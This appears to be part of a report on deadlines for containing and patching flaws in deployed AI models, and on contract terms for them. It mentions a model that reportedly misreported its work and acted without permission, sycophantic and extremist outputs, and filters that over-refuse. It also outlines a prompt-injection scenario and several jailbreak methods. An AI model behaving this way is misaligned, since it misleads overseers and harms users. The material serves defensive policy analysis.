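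Engineers can tighten a filter faster than they can build one. Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these extra refusals a safety margin. In an emergency, a provider could widen this margin within hours, but it would then refuse more honest users. A new filter takes longer because the provider has to collect examples of the attack, train the filter on them and measure how many harmless requests it blocks.

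A developer can roll a model back to an earlier version without knowing what went wrong, but this helps only if an update introduced the flaw. The email assistant has probably followed hidden instructions in every version, so there is no safe version to go back to.

In further training, engineers show the model examples of better behaviour, and a program adjusts the model's parameters so that it behaves more like them. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. This schedule doesn't show how fast OpenAI could work under pressure, but ten weeks is far longer than 24 hours.

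Providers can also make small changes to a live model. An Anthropic announcement quoted in Willison (2026) lists three methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal signals to push its behaviour in one direction) and training only a small set of parameters. Anthropic planned to use them on about 0.03 percent of Fable 5's traffic to make the model less useful to people building competing models, without making the change visible to the affected users. The same methods could repair a narrow safety flaw, but they could also change a deployer's product without the deployer knowing, which is a good reason for contracts to require notice of repairs as well as flaws.

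A provider also cannot assume that its next model will be a safe replacement. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but less honest about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI found these problems before release, so no deployed model needed repair, but any customer relying on the new model to fix an existing flaw would have had to keep waiting.

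### Times in documented cases

The table measures time from the day the fault or faulty feature went live. Its last column gives the time until the company published a written account.

| Case | Went live | First step to limit harm | Repair or reversal | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 25, 2025 | 2 days | About 4 days | 7 days |
| Grok's extremist posts | July 7, 2025 | 16 hours | Within 4 days | 4 days |
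| Claude serving bug in Sonnet 4 | August 5, 2025 | None before the repair | 30 days | 35 days |
| Claude serving bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | August 26, 2025 | None before the repair | 10 days | 14 days |
| Grok's sexualised images | December 29, 2025 | 11 days | Incomplete after 36 days | Not dated |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | None before the repair | 34 days | 50 days |
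| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | None before the repair | 15 days | 28 days |
| Claude Code: length limits | April 16, 2026 | None before the repair | 4 days | 7 days |
| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 3 days | 22 days | 21 days |

The GPT-4o case is a clear example of several layers changing in turn. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had seen enough to act, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

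When OpenAI published its analysis on May 2, it still had only an early assessment of the cause. Several changes had each looked beneficial but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, and it had overruled expert testers who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists longer-term changes still to be made to training, system prompts and safeguards, but gives no dates.

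Anthropic's serving bugs lasted longer because people noticed them late. According to Anthropic's status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug affected a small percentage of requests from August 5 and more from August 29, until it was fixed on September 4. The second ran from August 26 to September 5. Three days after posting the notice, Anthropic found that the second bug had also affected another model, Opus 3, so the ten days in the table are too few for customers of that model. Anthropic had fixed both bugs before it posted the notice, so a deployer whose summaries got worse in August could have blamed its own software for a month. A later technical account covered three bugs in all.

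The Claude Code faults of 2026 show why noticing takes so long. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes affected different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. One change introduced a bug that deleted the assistant's record of its reasoning after every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to see, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. By contrast, the company removed the faulty length limits as soon as it traced the problem to them by testing the prompt with one line removed at a time.

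One of the three was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, told users so in the product, and reversed the decision after complaints. A sensible contract would class this as a missed quality target at most. Customers were angry about all of it. Fortune (2026) reports that several power users cancelled subscriptions, that some complained of being "gaslit", and that a senior executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic could easily have sent an early notice stating only that it was investigating complaints, which would have addressed part of that anger.

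On July 7, 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, a code change restored obsolete instructions to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, and Grok began praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the team noticed the next morning and that the change had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot. Engineers then experimented with removing instructions until they found three that had caused the behavior, including one telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".

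The 16-hour figure relies on xAI's own account of the cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a change in Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, the fault was several days old. A deadline that runs from the start of a fault therefore depends on an investigation by the company that is penalized if the fault is found to have started earlier.

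Six months later xAI was much slower. On December 29, 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, and users had it undress the people shown. Four days later, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that xAI had said nothing. An apology was circulating for an image of two young girls dated December 28, but Grok had written it at a user's request. No contract should accept an apology generated by the model as the provider's acknowledgement.

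On January 9 the company restricted the feature to paying users. By then Grok had produced over three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, according to a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate reported by The Independent. Almost 25,000 of the images showed children. On January 14, X blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing real people into revealing clothes, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI had silenced Grok within a day in July, so the response probably took 11 days because the company was unwilling to switch the feature off sooner, not because its engineers were unable to.

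The block only partly worked. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed it but kept open the investigation it had begun on January 12. Desmarais (2026) reported a new analysis that found people were still making explicit images with Grok. Nine reporters tested Grok in early February for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it still sexualised people even when the reporters told it that those people did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that Grok's public account, the most closely watched route, no longer produced as many of these images.

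The latest case with precise times is an outage. On November 27, 2026, Anthropic posted that Claude Fable 5.2 was returning more errors than usual, and six minutes later it posted that a fix was out. Engineers had already identified the cause when they posted about the errors, and Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) does not give the time the errors began. Monitoring software can count failed requests, but it does not count a well-written wrong answer as one.

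These cases may not be typical, because companies chose to explain them or journalists pursued them. Most also began with a change that the provider could undo, but Fable 5's jailbreak did not, and its repair took about three weeks.

### Quick repairs in research and in use

Researchers have tried to shorten that time by training filters on very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each jailbreak strategy, had a language model write many variations on it, and used the variations to train a filter that inspects incoming requests. Their best method cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15 on jailbreaks that differed from the training material.

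The gap between those two numbers can determine whether a fix meets a contract's requirements. If an attack works 60 percent of the time and the agreed limit is 1 percent, a 240-fold reduction brings the rate to 0.25 percent, which counts as a repair, while a 15-fold reduction leaves it at 4 percent, which does not. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has about a 12 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and about an 87 percent chance in the second.

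A filter also has to let legitimate requests through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals a day on a service with a million daily requests. The filters in a successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), refused 0.05 percent of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Engineers can extend the written list and retrain the filters when a new attack appears. But a well-funded team had tuned the filters behind these figures for some time, mostly against questions about weapons, so a filter built over a weekend would probably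 do worse.

Anthropic's commercial model Fable 5 returned to service 19 days after its suspension. That period included negotiations with the government, so the engineering may have taken much less time. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic added a filter that stops nearly all such attempts and passes each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, but it doesn't give a rate.

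Reducing false alarms can take longer than blocking the attack. Fable 5 launched with broad filters for biology as well. Two months later, on August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a version that passed about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Until then, people asking about lab results or symptoms were more likely to get the weaker model.

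Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, attach the repair to the model as a short learned prefix, made of numbers rather than words, that goes in front of every prompt. It increases the model's size by only 0.003 percent. They report improvements on toxic language, bias and harmful requests comparable to those of a newer, safer release. The prefix steers the old model towards the behaviour of a safer one, so it can help a provider transfer a fix from one model to another but is much less useful to a provider that has no safer model to imitate.

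Attackers have been getting faster too. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes a method that starts from a harmful request garbled enough that the model accepts it. A program then removes the garbling step by step while adjusting a piece of attack text that keeps the model answering. By the end the request reads normally, and the attack text often works on other requests. In April 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute took no more than six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across many questions on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Few attackers have that institute's skills, but a provider that needs three weeks for each filter cannot count on staying ahead of those who do. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

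### Why a patch can miss the flaw

Suppose the provider of the email assistant trains its model on 500 messages that contain the researcher's hidden sentence, with the correct response to each. The model might learn that text inside a message is never an instruction, or it might learn only to ignore sentences that look like this one. Either lesson produces correct answers on all 500 messages, and nothing in the training favours the general one. If the model learned the narrower lesson, an attacker could still succeed by moving the instruction into a calendar invitation or writing it in Welsh.

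A filter has the same weakness because it learns the features that separate its attack examples from ordinary requests, and those features may reflect the reporter's wording rather than what makes the request dangerous.

Anthropic's own research provides some experimental evidence of this problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested several ways to stop older Claude models misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training cases looked quite different from the test cases. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

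These results suggest that a provider under a deadline has a reason to choose the worse repair. Training on the reported cases is the easiest and most obvious way to pass a test made from them. Broader training may remove more of the flaw, but the provider must first work out what the model failed to learn, and even then the result is uncertain. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from one company's models, though that company has good reason to want such training to work.

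A contract can make the narrow repair less attractive by changing how the parties verify it. The tester should withhold several kinds of variation from the provider. For the email assistant, these could include other languages, attachments, calendar invitations and instructions split across two messages. The agreed limit should apply to each kind separately, since a good average can hide one kind that still works every time. The tester should also try every route to the model, because the reporters' experience with Grok suggests that a provider may repair the public one first.

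### Models that anyone can download

A hosted provider can update a model for every customer on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. People have copied the parameters to their own machines, compressed them to run on smaller ones and trained them further. The developer usually has no list of these people and no way to alter their copies. After OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, the Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator, Roetzer, as saying that nobody could have rolled back an open model in that way.

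A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can return to the previous version in minutes if it kept one. Nobody can force a new version on it, whereas users of GPT-4o had no choice. But the developer cannot decide which version everyone runs. The same is true of ordinary software patches, but an attacker who wants the flaw will keep the old copy indefinitely, and can remove added safeguards by training the model a little more. No patch can therefore close a flaw that consists of the model helping the person who runs it to cause harm.

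The developer still has useful things to do when the user is honest and the danger comes from a third party, as it does with the email assistant:

- It can publish a warning that names the affected versions and the feature to switch off.
- It can replace the files at the official download page and ask companies that host the model for others to do the same.
- It can release a filter for deployers to run beside the model.
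- It can release a small add-on instead of a whole new model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an addition of 0.003 percent is about 2 million numbers, or a few megabytes, where the full model takes up well over 100 gigabytes.

An add-on made for the original model may not work on a copy that somebody has trained further, so each deployer has to test it. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can do everything a closed provider can except, perhaps, train the next version, so customers can reasonably ask it for the same containment deadline.

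### What a provider can promise

A provider that runs the model can promise to contain a flaw within hours if it has built and tested the necessary controls beforehand. It can turn off outgoing mail, change the system prompt or tighten an existing filter without knowing why the model misbehaves. Reversing an update takes about a day and requires a stored copy of the old version that is ready to run. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic said that for the most severe jailbreaks it would "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity", and that it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This promise is welcome, but it sets no deadline for finishing the mitigations, and it applies only after severity is confirmed, a step the provider controls.

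Several of the faults in the table went unrepaired for weeks because nobody had recognised them, so a 24-hour limit on containment would not have shortened the delay. For faults that build up slowly, regular tests on a fixed set of questions would help the customer more than switching the model off faster.

A provider can reasonably promise a newly trained filter within weeks. Fable 5's filter took less than three weeks, including talks, but few other repairs of this kind have public dates, so 30 days seems a fair opening position. The contract should state both the share of attacks the filter must stop and the share of ordinary requests it may block. Without a limit on blocked ordinary requests, a provider could meet the attack target by refusing nearly everything.

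No provider can honestly promise a date for removing a flaw from the trained model, because it does not know whether its first attempt will generalise, and a hurried one may do harm elsewhere. The duty can therefore only be one of effort, and Dunne's warning about "commercially reasonable efforts" applies unless the contract specifies that effort. The contract could require the provider to run the agreed test every two weeks, send deployers the measured rate, and describe what it tried and what it will try next. It could also forbid the provider from lifting the containment until the rate on unseen variations falls below the limit. The provider would then bear part of the cost of a slow repair, because the feature it sells would stay switched off.

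## Scheduled updates and emergency patches

A provider that has contained a flaw still has to decide when to release the repair. Releasing it early ends the danger sooner but leaves less time to test whether it breaks anything else. Software vendors handle this by separating scheduled updates from emergency patches.

A scheduled update is a change released on an announced date after full testing. Microsoft, for example, has published most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of the month since 2003. Customers can set aside staff for that day, try the fixes on a few machines and then install them everywhere. An emergency patch is a change released outside the normal schedule with shortened testing. Microsoft released one in July 2021 for a flaw in the Windows printing service, a week before that month's scheduled update, because the details were already public. Customers tolerate these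 interruptions because they are rare. If a vendor called every fix an emergency, its customers could no longer plan for updates and would soon stop rushing to install them.

### What is different about a model

Each customer decides when to install an ordinary software patch, and cautious customers can wait to see whether it causes trouble for others. But a change to a hosted model reaches every customer at once, including thousands the flaw never affected. For example, training the model to ignore instructions hidden in email could also change how it reads contracts for a law firm that has no email assistant.

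A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Regressions tend to show up as new refusals, altered formats or lost accuracy. Fable 5's first biology filters are an example of excessive refusals, since they sent nearly seven times as many questions to a weaker model as the revised filters did.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A reader would have skipped over the marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have failed.

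Losses of accuracy, such as the 3 percent drop that Claude Code's length limits caused, can be too small to detect with quick testing. Suppose an update lowers the share of a customer's tasks that a model completes from 90 percent to 87 percent. By the formula Kaur used for comparing two versions, testers need about 1,400 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. With 100 tasks per version, they would detect it about one time in six. An emergency patch therefore carries more risk than a scheduled update, even if its engineers were careful.

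### Version pinning and retirement

Deployers protect themselves against unwanted changes by staying on a dated version of a model, a practice called version pinning. Providers commonly sell a model under both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which moves to newer versions as they appear. In its late-2025 Gemini documentation, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the version behind a name ending in "latest".

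A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice when it withdrew its GPT-4.5 preview that year. People who use a provider's own app may get no notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after they complained.

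Pinning a model version typically keeps the trained model unchanged, but not the filters and serving software around it. Customers who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 still got worse answers because of Anthropic's serving bugs. A contract that promises a stable version should list what stays the same and require notice when the provider changes anything else that affects answers.

A flaw in the pinned version itself is harder to handle. The provider could change that version without renaming it, but the customer would then lose the stability it pinned the version for and might not know why its product had changed. The provider could instead release a repaired version under a new date and withdraw the old one early, or keep the old version running with a containment measure, such as a block on outgoing mail. It could also let the customer stay on the flawed version and accept the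 risk.

Whether a customer should be able to accept the risk depends on who would be harmed. A firm that uses the assistant to sort its own invoices can reasonably decide that a known flaw costs less than retesting its product, but the office-software firm can't accept the risk of a mailbox leak on behalf of everyone who has written to its users. For flaws that endanger outsiders, the provider should be able to impose containment on pinned versions immediately.

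Sixty days is a sensible notice period for retiring an outdated model but far too long to leave a leak open. Two weeks would often be too short for a hospital that has to check a new version before clinicians rely on it. If containment is required from the first day, the hospital can have 60 days to check the new version.

### A rule for deciding

Releasing early saves some hours of harm and adds some risk of a bad regression. A provider should patch now if

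harm per hour × hours saved > extra chance of a bad regression × cost of that regression.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the email flaw causes $2,000 of harm an hour and full testing would take 120 hours. Testing would cut the chance of a bad regression from 10 percent to 1 percent, and such a regression would cost the provider's customers $1,500,000 in total. Patching now avoids 2,000 × 120 = $240,000 of harm and adds 0.09 × 1,500,000 = $135,000 of expected regression cost, so the provider should patch now. If the flaw caused only $500 of harm an hour, patching now would avoid only $60,000, and the provider should wait for the tests. The two options break even at $1,125 of harm an hour.

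Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the rule shows how far off an estimate must be to change the decision. If harm is $2,000 an hour, patching now is the better choice as long as the hurried patch has less than a 17 percent chance of causing a bad regression.

The rule also assumes that the hurried patch works. If the patch has only a 50 percent chance of removing the flaw, the expected harm it avoids falls to $120,000, and waiting becomes slightly better. This reduction may be large for a trained model, because a narrow repair can miss reworded attacks.

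A third choice is to contain the flaw, test the repair for 120 hours and then release it. Suppose the provider contains the flaw by switching off outgoing mail, which costs customers $300 an hour in lost use and stops 95 percent of the harm. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, including the 1 percent regression risk that remains after testing.

| Choice | Harm of $2,000 an hour | Harm of $500 an hour |
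|---|---|---|
| Patch now | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Leave the flaw open and test for 120 hours | $255,000 | $75,000 |
| Contain the flaw and test for 120 hours | $63,000 | $54,000 |

Containment is the cheapest choice in both columns, by a wide margin when the flaw is serious. It costs less than patching now as long as the lost use and the remaining harm total less than $1,125 an hour.

That advantage shrinks as the repair takes longer. In the $2,000 case, containment costs $400 an hour, so after about 14 days it has used up the $135,000 the provider saved by not rushing. Repairs to trained models often take longer than that. A provider that has contained a flaw should therefore repeat the calculation about once a week, because an early release becomes less risky as more of the testing is completed.

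The answer also depends on whose losses the provider counts. If it owes refunds to deployers but nothing to the people whose mail leaks, it will undercount the harm and wait too long to patch. A deployer that never uses email would still prefer that the provider wait, since it bears the risk of regressions and gains nothing from the patch.

### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file describing new attack behaviour for its Falcon program to detect. Falcon ran inside the core of Windows, so the faulty file crashed the whole computer, often at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

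CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a new file that used 21 inputs when Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it. The company's automatic checker, which also assumed 21 inputs, passed the new file. CrowdStrike had treated the success of the earlier files as evidence that new ones were safe.

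The more instructive mistake was releasing the file to all customers at once. CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it exempted detection files because attackers change their methods quickly. Customers who had pinned an older version of the program therefore crashed with the rest. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing detection files in stages and gave customers control over when they receive them.

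In a staged release, the vendor sends a change to a small share of customers, watches for problems and then widens the release. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed and the company would probably have learned of the fault within minutes.

Releasing a patch in stages can also change whether the provider should patch now or wait. For the flaw that causes $500 of harm an hour, the patching rule favors waiting. Suppose the provider instead releases the untested patch to 1 percent of traffic for six hours and catches four out of five bad regressions before they spread. The expected extra cost of a regression falls from $135,000 to about $28,000, while the harm avoided falls only from $60,000 to $57,000, because the other 99 percent of traffic waits six more hours for the patch. Patching now in stages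 is then better than waiting.

However, a six-hour stage may not reveal a subtle regression in a model. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the flattery in its GPT-4o update, so a one-day stage would probably have missed it. Stages help most when the provider compares the new version with the old one on a fixed set of tasks, including examples from customers, instead of waiting for complaints.

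The outage is weaker evidence against emergency patches than people sometimes suggest, because CrowdStrike was sending out a routine file, not repairing a flaw in Falcon or trying to meet a deadline. The file went through a fast channel that lacked the protections of the slow one. Rollback is also easier for a hosted model, because the provider can restore the old version on its own servers without touching customers' machines. But rollback can't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

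### The PHP emergency of 2026

PHP, a language that runs about 70 percent of websites, needed an emergency patch in October 2026. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in the first, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind incomplete data that PHP later treated as valid.

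Much of the timeline below comes from the Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) adds the leak to that timeline, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects observations from Amazon and others.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the memory flaw |
| August 11, 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could exploit it |
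| October 17 | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers spread online, with a wrong severity score |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| October 21, before 08:00 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes the fix ahead of the agreed time |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |
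| November 19 | PHP repairs seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix |

The delay that began in 2024 came partly from fear of regressions. The team had several possible repairs, but one would have broken existing programs, another could have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third required changes to thousands of add-ons. The team worked by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly. Nobody had found a practical attack, so the estimated harm per hour was close to zero and waiting looked reasonable under the patching rule. That estimate became wrong as soon as AI-assisted researchers found a working attack. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and is moving towards majority decisions. If a provider postpones a repair because nobody has exploited the flaw, it should set a date to reconsider.

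PHP needed ten weeks to release a fix after the danger was clear. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains why. The project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the packages that people install. The team gave these distributors the patch in advance and helped coordinate fixes for versions it no longer supports. Before release day, it also arranged containment with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, which could block attacks on sites that had not yet patched.

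Every organisation that knows about a flaw could leak it. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user did not know about the restrictions. Chainguard broke the embargo deliberately. According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), its chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified shipping the fix, but Barnes thinks those reports don't hold up. Amazon recorded attempted attacks before the release but couldn't tell whether they would have worked on real systems. Even so, shipping the fix early protected Chainguard's customers but let attackers study it while everybody else waited for it.

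In its advance notice, quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), PHP reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks appeared. When the identifiers leaked, the team moved the release forward by one day rather than two because distributors were still packaging the fix.

On release day, website operators still had to work out whether they used PHP and where to get the new version, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many went offline until they could patch. Finland shut its public government web services and Wikipedia's owner took some systems down, according to BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations that could not fix the problem to consider going offline too. Greig (2026)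 reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of sites went offline.

The attacks did less damage than many had feared. The security firm Wiz reported a limited number of attempts, and one explanation is that the attack was unreliable on busy servers, where other requests disturbed the memory it needed. The worst case Tsai records is a campaign that took control of 25 servers. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The fast patching and the shutdowns may partly explain the limited damage, and site owners on October 21 could not have known that the attack was unreliable. Going offline for a few hours as a precaution caused little disruption for a city council, though more for a shop.

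The November repair is the clearest evidence on the effects of haste, but it is mixed. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the fix was incomplete. The early release was not solely to blame, because the team had been working on the flaw for ten weeks and lost only the last day. The same mistake could appear in many places in PHP's code, and Dusch, who coordinated the response, had warned that missing one would be a problem. Extra time helps only if testers look for variants of the flaw.

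PHP treated a related but lesser flaw differently. On October 23 it told users to switch off one setting and left the repair for the next regular release, due in November, about four weeks later. Muncaster (2026), in *PHP Publishes Mitigation Advice for New RCE Flaw*, reports that PHP thought most sites were unlikely to be affected. Containing the flaw first and repairing it in a scheduled update was sensible because few attackers could use it.

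A hosted provider would avoid much of PHP's trouble. It has no distributors to coordinate unless other cloud companies run copies of its model, and attackers cannot study a patch that stays on its servers. It also doesn't have to wait for customers to install anything. According to Greig, Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. But PHP's slow distribution also gave site owners some control over when they changed, which customers of a hosted model have to get through the contract.

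### Terms that follow

A contract should set short deadlines for containment and notice, and longer ones for the tested repair. A short repair deadline backed by a refund can lead the provider to release an untested patch even when customers would be better off waiting for the tests, as in the $500 example. If the provider owed $100,000 in refunds for missing a 24-hour repair deadline, patching now would avoid both that payment and $60,000 of harm. The $160,000 total exceeds the $135,000 of regression risk, so the provider would release the untested patch and its customers would bear the consequences.

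The following terms would fit a flaw in the top severity level. The times are proposals, not an industry standard.

| Duty | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 24 hours from the agreed trigger | Applies to pinned versions too |
| Notice to deployers | 24 hours from the same trigger | Names the versions and the feature at risk |
| Filter or other outer repair | 30 days | Limits on missed attacks and on blocked ordinary requests |
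| Change to the trained model | An announced date, revised openly if it slips | Full regression tests, then a staged release |
| Withdrawal of the flawed version | 60 days after the repaired version appears | Containment stays on until then |

The contract should still permit emergency patches when containment is unavailable or harms customers more than the flaw does. The patch should contain only the repair and go to a small share of traffic first, even if that stage lasts only an hour. The provider should tell deployers when it makes the change and finish any skipped tests afterwards.

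PHP's reservation about early release is worth copying. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI proposed a broader version after the same emergency. Its process would reopen the timeline if attackers exploit the flaw, details leak, a public patch reveals it, or a stalled repair raises the risk to users. A model contract could list the same events as reasons to turn a scheduled update into an emergency patch. OpenAI also proposed using its most capable models to search a patch for ways around it, which a provider could do during the staged release.

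A right to roll back lets a deployer return to the previous version if the repair breaks its product. The right is useful only if the provider keeps that version running for a stated period, perhaps 30 days. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but a deployer can't use a model that is only stored. The old version still has the flaw, so the provider should keep the containment switched on for any deployer that rolls back. The email assistant would then summarise messages as it did before the repair, but it still couldn't send any.

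## What enforcement has achieved in IT contracts

If a provider promises to contain a serious flaw within 24 hours but takes a week, the contract's remedies determine what the delay costs the provider. In ordinary IT contracts, these remedies are usually small compared with the customer's loss, and customers often fail to claim them. The best evidence of faster repairs comes from outside these contracts, where researchers threaten to publish flaws.

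### What a customer can claim

Besides the service credit, other contract terms determine what a customer can do or claim when a vendor misses a deadline. A termination right lets the customer leave early without paying for the rest of the term, and damages compensate it for losses it can prove the breach caused. A liability cap limits the total the vendor can owe, often to the fees from the previous twelve months, and a "sole remedy" clause makes the service credit the customer's only claim for a missed service level. An audit right lets the customer, or an examiner it appoints, inspect the vendor's records. A holdback lets the customer withhold part of the fee until the vendor has finished agreed work.

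Contracts often exclude consequential damages too, which are losses that follow indirectly from the breach, such as sales the customer missed while its service was down.

Amazon's standard terms for rented servers give customers a credit of 10 percent of their fee if the service is available less than 99.99 percent of the month, 30 percent if availability is below 99 percent, and the whole fee if it is below 95 percent. Customers have about two months to claim the credit, which is their only remedy.

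Dunne advised customers to add a savings clause, which preserves their other claims when they accept a credit. He also advised them to describe credits as a genuine estimate of the value they lost, because courts often refuse to enforce a penalty. This limits how large a credit can be. A $1 million refund for a late status update might get a vendor to send updates on time, but a court could strike it down.

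Suppose a deployer pays its provider $50,000 a month for the model behind an email assistant. The provider misses its deadline for containing a mailbox leak by days, and the deployer loses $400,000, including $300,000 in cancelled subscriptions. If the contract credits 10 percent of the monthly fee for a missed deadline, the deployer gets $5,000, or 1.25 percent of its loss. Other terms would give very different results.

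| Terms | Deployer recovers |
|---|---|
| 10 percent credit as the sole remedy | $5,000 |
| Damages, capped at one month's fee | $50,000 |
| Damages, capped at twelve months' fees, cancelled subscriptions excluded | $100,000 |
| Damages, capped at twelve months' fees, cancelled subscriptions included | $400,000 |

The table assumes that the missed deadline caused the whole loss. In practice, the deployer would have to subtract the harm that occurred before the deadline, because the provider promised fast containment, not a flawless model. If $250,000 of the loss arose in the first 24 hours, the deployer could claim at most the other $150,000 in damages.

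A provider can see the credit as a fee for being late. If the credit is $5,000 and calling in engineers over a weekend costs $30,000, a provider with one customer saves $25,000 by missing the deadline. But a hosted provider that is late to contain a flaw misses the deadline for every affected deployer at once. If 1,000 deployers have the same terms, it owes $5 million in credits, or $500,000 if only one in ten files a claim. Credits that look trivial to each customer can therefore influence a hosted provider, as long as it pays them automatically or enough customers claim them.

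### After the deadline has passed

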